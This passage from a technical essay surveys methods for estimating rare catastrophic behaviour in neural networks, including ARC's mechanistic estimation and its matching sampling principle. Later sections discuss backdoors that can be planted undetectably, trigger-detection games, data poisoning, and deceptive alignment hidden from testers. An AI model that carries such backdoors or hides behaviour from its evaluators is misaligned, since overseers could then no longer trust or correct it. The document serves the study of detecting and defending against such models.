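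The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and in each wedge the difference between the network's two output scores has the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ positive.

The network should switch its answer exactly where x₀ = x₁. In two of the wedges, a₀ and a₁ agree only to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the switch happens at a slightly wrong angle. The share of inputs that fall between the actual boundary and the correct one is about

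1/(2π · 2¹¹), or one in 13,000.

The researchers calculated this estimate from the weights with a handful of operations, and it is very close to the error rate they measured. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The errors are near-ties, though, rather than a separate kind of behavior that someone would have to discover.

The method quickly becomes impractical because the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth. For a network with 32 parameters, researchers at the Alignment Research Center used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They have not done this for a network with 432 parameters, even though it makes a mistake on almost 5% of its inputs. The center says that an estimate competitive with sampling would be a major breakthrough for most of the larger models in the collection, none of which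 has more than 1,408 parameters.

### Exponentially weighted averages

An estimator can also make a rare mode visible without splitting, by giving large outputs more weight. For the running example, the average of exp(tX) is

E[exp(tX)] = exp(t²/2) · (1 − p + p·exp(td)).

The first factor is what the bulk would give alone. In the second, the mode contributes as much as the bulk when p·exp(td) is about 1, so

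t = ln(1/p)/d.

With p = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, this is 13.8/10, or about 1.4.

| t | Average without the mode | Average with the mode | Mode's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1331 | 1.1333 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.69 | 2.2% |
| 1.38 | 2.60 | 5.19 | 50% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 3,592 | 99.8% |

Such an average also gives an upper limit on the tail. For any distribution and any positive t,

P(X ≥ x) ≤ exp(−tx) · E[exp(tX)].

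This is the Chernoff bound. At x = 8, the best choice of t gives a bound of 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ for the running example, about 80 times the true probability. Six exact cumulants give a tighter bound of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, but the same six cumulants of a standard normal variable give 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, so this bound hardly depends on whether there is a mode. The best Chernoff bound for a standard normal variable is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Exponential averages therefore distinguish the two cases clearly, if we can compute them.

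Computing them is the hard part. Ordinary sampling doesn't help, because at t = 2 almost all of the average comes from one run in a million. A tester with 65,536 runs would usually get about 7.4 instead of 3,592. Low-order cumulants do not help either. The logarithm of the average is

ln E[exp(tX)] = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2! + κ₃t³/3! + …

and at t = 1.38 the mode should add ln 2, or 0.69, to this sum. Its contribution to the first six terms is only 0.016.

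The calculation is easy when X is a sum of independent parts, because the average of the exponential is then a product. Let S be the number of matching bits in the 20-bit trigger. The average of exp(sS) is exactly ((1 + eˢ)/2)²⁰, so the Chernoff bound gives

P(S ≥ 20) ≤ ((1 + e⁻ˢ)/2)²⁰.

The limit is 1.09 × 10⁻⁶ at s = 5 and approaches the true value of 2⁻²⁰ as s grows, with no need for splitting.

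The exponential average is harder to estimate at the next layer. The average of exp(10tT), where T is the output of the trigger neuron, should be about 2 at t = 1.38. If the estimator replaces T with a Gaussian, as covariance propagation does, it gets 1.001 and misses the mode again. To avoid this, it would have to propagate the exponential average itself through each activation function, which is difficult because their inputs are usually not independent. It would also have to choose the sign of t, because a positive t gives hardly any weight to a mode at −10.

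For a catastrophe detector C, the exponential average is 1 + p(eᵗ − 1), so computing it accurately is the same problem as computing p. Wu and Hilton's MHIS draws inputs with this kind of exponential weighting instead of calculating the average from the model's weights. This works only if its random walk reaches the mode.

### Terms chosen during training

A trained network may have only a few high-order cumulants that matter, in which case an estimator could keep those and ignore the rest. In the parity example in section 4, the only one that matters is of order 21. A layer of 256 units has about 4 × 10⁵⁰ such cumulants, but we can identify any one of them by listing its 21 units, which takes 168 bits.

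The Alignment Research Center calls this kind of information "advice". In *Competing with sampling*, it suggests that advice could specify which covariances an estimator should keep when there is no time to compute them all, or which third-order correlations are important. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes building up the advice during training and updating it at every step. This process would start from the existing method for random networks, since every network begins with random weights.

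The Alignment Research Center also suggests that the advice could describe a more structured distribution of weights, from which the trained network looks like an ordinary random draw. For the trigger neuron, this distribution might have 20 particular weights equal and the others random.

The center hopes that finding the advice would take at most a constant factor longer than training the model. If the two took equally long, the total time would double. Finding the advice may require watching the training process, because it can be hard to tell from the finished weights how the model works. The next section covers this problem.

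The center's work on networks with one hidden layer is a first step in this direction. These networks have random weights in the first layer and a second layer trained by gradient descent. The center does not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work here, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. Its method instead uses Hermite polynomials to write the number entering the final activation function as a polynomial in the inputs, and receives the coefficients as advice.

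The cumulants of this number are sums over ways of linking copies of the polynomial. For example, if the polynomial is c(x² − 1) and x is standard normal, each copy has two factors of x to link to factors in other copies. Two copies can be linked in 2 ways and three copies in 8 ways, so the variance is 2c² and the third cumulant is 8c³. With many inputs and high degrees, the number of terms is enormous. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported that the coefficients would fit in the advice if the hidden layer was wide enough, and that it had made substantial but incomplete progress on adding up the terms. If the hidden layer is extremely wide compared with the input, there is enough time to add them up by brute force.

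Even a complete solution might miss a rare mode. The method calculates cumulants of one number, and even six exact cumulants give little information about a rare catastrophe, as section 3 showed. To detect such a mode, the estimator would need either cumulants of very high order or some other use of the coefficients.

Progress on advice in general has been limited. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that the center does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the center's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks every behavior of a network very likely has an explanation, but he sees a less than 50%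 chance that finding the explanation is about as easy as finding the behavior.

### Losses that count the tail

The Alignment Research Center's proposal to model activations as a sum of independent features (section 4) needs a better measure of fit than the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Omitting the one-in-a-million mode increases that divergence by only 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. The center considers defining a suitable loss one of the main open questions.

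A more suitable loss would have to give the mode more weight, for example by weighting each output by exp(tx), with t = 1.38, before comparing the distributions. Half of the weighted distribution then comes from the mode, and omitting the mode adds about 24 to the divergence. However, this weighting requires the average that was hard to compute above, and it works only if we know in which direction the mode lies.

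A loss can also be too sensitive to the tail. The χ² distance from section 3 is about p² · exp(d²), so at 10 standard deviations, even a mode with probability 10⁻²⁰ contributes about 2,700. A fitting procedure that used this distance could end up fitting only modes that will never occur. The scoring rules for rare probabilities in section 5 avoid this because they depend on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, but we would need to know the true probability to use them for fitting.

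### Changes in the weights

If fine-tuning introduced the mode, the change in the weights may contain evidence of it. In one step of gradient descent, a layer's weight matrix changes by

ΔW = −η Σ δᵢxᵢᵀ,

where xᵢ is the layer's input on training example i, δᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and η is the step size. Suppose that 250 examples contain a trigger and push the weights in the same direction, while 10,000 others push them along that direction by similar amounts but with random signs. The triggered examples contribute 250 units and the others typically about √10,000, or 100. The largest directions of ΔW, which its singular vectors give, may then point to the trigger.

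A mode's effect on the weights depends on how often its trigger appeared in training, not on how often users will send it, so a mode with p = 10⁻⁶ in deployment can still change the weights substantially. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger in such changes. A tester needs weights from before the fine-tuning that do not already contain the mode. The size of the change can reveal a mode, but it doesn't measure how often the mode will occur, so the tester still needs an estimate of p.

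### The matching sampling principle

We also need a way to decide whether a mechanistic estimate is good enough. The center's standard is the matching sampling principle, which Hilton describes as a conjecture. In simplified form, it says that every trained network has an explanation, no longer than its list of weights up to a constant factor, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling. If the estimator has about as much time as N runs of the network, its squared error should be at most

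Var[M(x)]/N,

where M(x) here includes the catastrophe detector.

The full statement in *Competing with sampling* gives the network a second input, the context, and averages the squared error and the variance over random contexts. Without the context, the explanation could simply contain the answer. With random contexts, the estimator has to produce many different estimates for the same network.

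For a single context, this standard is very easy to meet when the catastrophe is rare. A detector that returns 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p). An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of p², so it meets the standard if

p² ≤ p(1 − p)/N, which means p ≤ 1/(N + 1).

For p = 10⁻⁶ and the 5,695 runs from the random-network experiment in section 5, the standard allows an error of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 13 times p. An estimate of zero would pass, as would an estimate of ten times p. The standard also requires the estimator to be mechanistic, but this hardly excludes zero, because the center has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and *AlgZoo* counts an uninformed guess of 10% accuracy for a network with ten possible answers as a crude mechanistic estimate.

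An estimate of zero stops being good enough once N exceeds about 1/p, which is also when sampling would start to find the mode. It can become inadequate at a smaller N if the trigger is part of the context. Suppose the model always fails in contexts with the trigger and never fails in others. The output never varies within a context, so the standard allows no error, and an estimate of zero is wrong whenever the trigger is present. But this case only tests whether the estimator recognizes the failure once someone has supplied the trigger.

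A limit on the relative error would be a more useful test for rare modes. An answer of zero would fail it. Wu and colleagues kept the relative error below 30% for some of the rare events in section 5.

The Alignment Research Center aims only to match sampling because some functions have no structure left for an estimator to use. Its example is a function of 100 bits whose output depends only on the first 10, in a pattern that looks random. An estimator with time to check 512 of the 1,024 combinations of these 10 bits can assume that the remaining outputs are split evenly between 0 and 1. If the outputs behave like fair coin flips, this is a modest improvement over 512 random samples, with about a quarter of the squared error.

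The center expects a much larger advantage on trained networks, which have more structure. It argues that a method that matches sampling on every network must be able to use any structure the explanation describes, and that this structure can save a lot of work, as it did with the three independent conditions. If the method does worse than sampling, the center concludes that the explanation is incomplete. But matching sampling doesn't show that the explanation is complete, because an explanation that leaves out a mode rarer than 1/N can still lead to an estimate of zero, which meets the standard.

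## Can a rare mode be hidden from every efficient test?

In theory, a rare mode can be hidden from every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time). Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoored networks that no such test can distinguish from clean ones, even with access to all the weights. The known proofs cover very simple networks or functions that an attacker has designed. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid these limits by using information from the model's training.

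### A mode in one unknown direction

Section 3 covered how much we can learn about a rare mode from the moments of a single number. A network layer has many numbers, and a rare mode may stand out only in one combination of them. Suppose the 256 activations of a layer are independent standard normal variables, except that a rare mode shifts them by 10 standard deviations in one direction. The mode typically shifts them by only 10/√256, or about 0.6, standard deviations along a random direction.

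Statisticians study a harder version of this problem called non-Gaussian component analysis. Each sample X is a vector with n entries. X follows some distribution A along one hidden direction v and is standard normal in all perpendicular directions. The first k − 1 moments of A match those of a standard normal variable, but the k-th does not. The task is to find v, or at least to tell whether such a direction exists.

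The Hermite polynomials from section 3 show why this is difficult. If a tester examines a direction u that has cosine c with v, then

E[Heₖ(u·X)] = cᵏ · E[Heₖ(a)], for a drawn from A,

and the averages of all lower orders are zero. For a random direction, c is about 1/√n. At n = 256 and k = 8, the factor cᵏ is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the data look Gaussian in almost every direction.

*Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that a number of samples proportional to n contains enough information to find v. However, the known general methods that need so few samples essentially try every direction on a fine grid, which takes exponential time. The efficient general methods use the k-th moments and need about n^(k/2) samples. At n = 256, that is 65,536 samples for k = 4, about 4.3 billion for k = 8 and 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for k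 = 12.

Researchers have proved that several classes of algorithms cannot do much better:

- Statistical-query algorithms work with averages of bounded functions over the data and never see individual samples. They need n^Ω(k) samples, meaning n raised to at least a constant multiple of k, or more than polynomial time.
- Low-degree tests compute a low-degree polynomial of the samples and check whether its value is unusually large. Similar lower bounds apply to them.
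- Sum-of-squares algorithms solve optimization problems built from polynomials, and become more powerful and more expensive as the degree rises. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, up to a degree that grows slightly more slowly than √(log n), they fail with noticeably fewer than n^(k/2) samples. The proof requires some mild conditions on A.

These bounds do not cover every algorithm. When A takes only discrete values, methods based on lattices (regular grids of points) find v efficiently with a number of samples proportional to n, however many moments match. These methods fail badly if A contains even a little noise.

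This kind of hiding is much easier when one component is small. *Beyond Parallel Pancakes* (Buhai and Steurer, 2023) studies mixtures of Gaussians that have the same covariance and hardly overlap. If such a mixture matches the first t moments of a single Gaussian, its smallest component must have a probability below 2^(−Ω(t)). If the unknown constant were 1, a mixture whose smallest component has a probability of 1% could match at most six moments, while one whose smallest component has a probability of one in a million could match at most 19.

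Buhai and Steurer also give an algorithm that distinguishes these mixtures from a Gaussian. If the smallest component has probability p, the algorithm needs about (n/p)^O(log(1/p)) samples. That number is manageable in theory for common components, but it is about 10¹¹⁶ for n = 256 and p = 10⁻⁶, with the constant again set to 1. The algorithm is sensitive to outliers, because a tiny fraction of them can imitate extremely rare components.

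All of these results apply to testers who have only samples. Someone with the network's weights might be able to read off the hidden direction. The trigger neuron in section 4, for example, has 20 equally large weights that point to the trigger.

### Undetectable backdoors

In some networks, a rare mode can stay hidden even from efficient tests that read the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The model seems to work well, but the company can get any application approved by changing a few details in it. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist in three settings.

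| What the tester has | Networks covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to chosen inputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| All weights and training data | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| All weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice, and cryptographers base encryption on them. Sparse principal component analysis looks for a direction that has few nonzero entries and along which the data vary more than expected.

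In the first setting, a tester with the weights might notice that there is a backdoor, but could not efficiently find any input on which the model differs from the original. In the other two settings, the tester cannot tell that there is a backdoor. These two results cover a much narrower class of networks, because the hidden layer keeps its random weights. Gradient descent normally changes all layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors can survive such training.

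The proofs rule out every polynomial-time test, including any based on cumulants and the method of Tran and colleagues from section 6. The probability given by cumulant propagation could still be correct. A backdoored model must be as accurate as a clean one on the test distribution, so the altered inputs must have almost no probability there. An estimate near zero would be correct for that distribution, but it would not measure the risk from altered applications that the bank might receive later.

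The bank can reduce the risk without detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the model's answers over several noisy copies of each input. This works if the correct answers vary smoothly and the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes. An attacker who knows the amount of noise may be able to make larger changes. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that users can sometimes provably weaken or remove a backdoor by querying the model, without looking at its weights. Whether this is possible depends on properties of the correct labels, which the attacker does not control.

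### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

A tester could also wait for a suspicious input and ask whether it is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and a function f from a known class. Every function in the class returns 0 or 1.
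2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of the inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete description of the function. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could too easily make the two cases look alike.

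If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones, so it measures how flexible the class is. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε), but at least 1/2,

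where Θ means "up to a constant factor".

The defender runs the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and uses the results to predict its value on the suspicious input. Because f* and f differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the sample has at least an 80% chance of containing none of those inputs. In that case, the prediction depends only on the behavior of f. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's actual output, the defender concludes that the input is a trigger. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each prediction uses about 200,000 inputs, and the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

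Rarity makes a mode harder to find by sampling, but in this game it helps the defender, who can draw more samples without including an altered input when ε is smaller. But the VC dimension of a large network is a serious obstacle. If it were a billion, the defender could do no better than guess against the best attacker at ε = 10⁻⁶, and would need ε far below one in a billion.

The prediction method behind this theorem also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defense exists if the class is efficiently learnable. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it almost perfectly from random examples. In a theoretical model where programs can consult a shared random function, at least one class has an efficient defense without being efficiently learnable. For the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size,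 no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. This result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell the rewritten versions of two circuits apart if the circuits behave identically.

The result for circuits is stronger than Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem in one respect, because the defender fails even when given the trigger. But it applies to circuits that an attacker has obfuscated. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of obfuscation, though a trained network could be hard to understand in a looser sense.

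A defender can use the structure of a decision tree instead of learning its behavior. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches an answer. If the input bits are fair and independent, an input follows a given path of t checks with probability 2⁻ᵗ. Suppose f and f* differ on the trigger, with f answering after a checks and f* after b. They also differ on every input that matches the trigger on the checked bits. Such inputs make up at least a 2^(−a−b) share of all inputs. For ε = 10⁻¹², a + b must be at least 40, so at least one of the two paths has 20 or more checks.

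In a tree with 1,000 possible endings, a random input follows a path of at least 20 checks with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The long path is therefore almost always in f*, so the defender can run the tree once on an input and flag it if it needs at least 20 checks.

Looking for unusual activity in each part of a function does not always reveal a rare mode. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a Boolean formula and an altered version that disagree on only one input. With 20 input bits, that is one of about a million possible inputs. On random inputs, every gate in the altered formula receives each possible pattern of inputs with probability at least 1/8, so a test that examined the gates one at a time would find nothing rare. But rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is true on only one input in 524,288.

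### Probabilities that are too hard to compute

A rare mode can also be hard to detect, even if nobody has hidden it, because the underlying mathematical problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a model that acts catastrophically exactly when its input makes every clause of a 3-CNF, the kind of logic formula from section 4, true. Checking one input is easy, but computer scientists believe that no efficient method can always tell whether any such input exists, or even roughly count how many there are.

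Section 4 described a function that is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or 1 on exactly one input, with no practical way to tell which. The center thinks that formulas from a suitable source would have the same property. If there are N′ possible inputs, a reasonable estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 1/(2N′), but an estimator limited to activations that real inputs produce must generally return 0.

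Estimating 0 instead of 1/(2N′) only doubles the mean squared error, from 1/(4N′²) to 1/(2N′²). But when a catastrophic input exists, an estimate of 1/(2N′) is too low by a factor of two, while an estimate of 0 misses the risk entirely. Always estimating 0 also gives developers nothing to reduce through training.

The inconsistent sets of moments mentioned in section 4 would allow an estimate of 1/(2N′), but the estimate is the same for harmless and dangerous formulas. To distinguish them, the estimator needs more information about where the formula came from.

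### What the training process knew

The center replies that the estimator needs only as much information as the process that produced the model had. Section 4 showed that the average over random formulas can be far too low for a formula that was not chosen at random. But if training selected the formula, some information available during training must have led to that selection, and a second process that follows the training should be able to record it.

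The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* makes this more precise. A training algorithm takes a random seed, which determines the starting weights and data order, and produces a trained network. An explaining algorithm takes the same seed and produces the advice described in section 7. With this advice, the estimator must match sampling on average over seeds as well as contexts.

The estimator has to rely on the advice being correct. Suppose the training algorithm examines a million random functions, each with 1,024 outputs that behave like fair coin flips, and keeps the one with the highest average. A typical average is within about 0.016 of 0.5, but the highest will be around 0.58. If the estimator treats the chosen function as an ordinary random one, it will estimate 0.5. The explaining algorithm observes the selection, so its advice can state that the function is unusual,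 but it may have no short proof of this.

The center considers this acceptable because the accuracy guarantee already covers the explaining algorithm. It also discusses a version in which the estimator could verify the advice. That version would multiply the estimator's allowed time by the size of the network's description. The center does not expect this to be feasible in practice.

### Who has the training record?

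The reply is most convincing when a developer trains its own model and keeps the data, random seeds and intermediate weights. Christiano and colleagues note that even their obfuscated circuits would be easy to check if the defender had the secret information used to build them. They suggest that access to the whole training process might similarly reveal deceptive alignment. They are more doubtful about defenses that learn a cleaner copy of a model, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

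Someone who downloads a model usually has only the weights. Even a complete record of training may not help if the trainer was dishonest. In Goldwasser and colleagues' two results for testers with full access, a dishonest trainer can use the correct algorithm and data and tamper only with the random numbers. The trainer can even reveal those numbers, because no efficient test can distinguish them from untampered ones. The customer could supply the random numbers and require proof that the trainer used them correctly, but this takes considerably more computation than ordinary training and doesn't solve the problem if the trainer also designs the training process.

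When an outsider has poisoned the data, the developer has the training record but doesn't know which examples are malicious. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies whether the outsider's trigger can still be too complex for anyone else to learn. Kaneko assumes that information about the trigger enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, which mark whether each input is a trigger.

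Under this assumption, any training process that installs the backdoor also learns to recognize the trigger. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker could run the same process and use the resulting model to detect the trigger, with the same error rates. If no efficient algorithm can learn to recognize the trigger, the attacker can't install the backdoor through efficient training either.

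Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of trigger that depended on a secret key. With the easier kind, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger both rose with the number of examples. With the harder kind, both stayed at chance.

This removes one possible barrier, but the developer still doesn't know where to look. Kaneko assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, and acknowledges that access to the weights does not provide them. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, poisoned documents made up only about a millionth of the largest model's training data, and nobody would have labeled them for the developer. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, control the random numbers or design poisoned inputs around a secret key.

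An explaining algorithm that follows training would at least process every poisoned document. Since the model learned the trigger from these documents, the training record should contain enough information to explain the mode, even if the attacker's plans remain secret. But the record doesn't include how often the attacker will use the trigger after deployment, so the estimator might find the mode and still have no good estimate of p.

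### Objections from a former researcher

No one has yet built an explaining algorithm for a realistic network, and some people who have worked on the problem doubt that it is possible. David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for a little more than a year, and his sequence of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, explains why he became skeptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC's staff recommend his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

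One of Matolcsi's objections is that the goal is unclear. The center accepts that some regularities in a network have no explanation, such as a function that happens to return 1 slightly less than half the time. He asks where to draw the line between these and the regularities an explanation must cover. A researcher who later returned to the center replied in 2026 that it now has much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions, and that these are bolder and easier to prove wrong.

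The matching sampling principle is one way to decide which modes an explanation must include, but it allows the explanation to leave out modes rarer than about 1/N (section 7).
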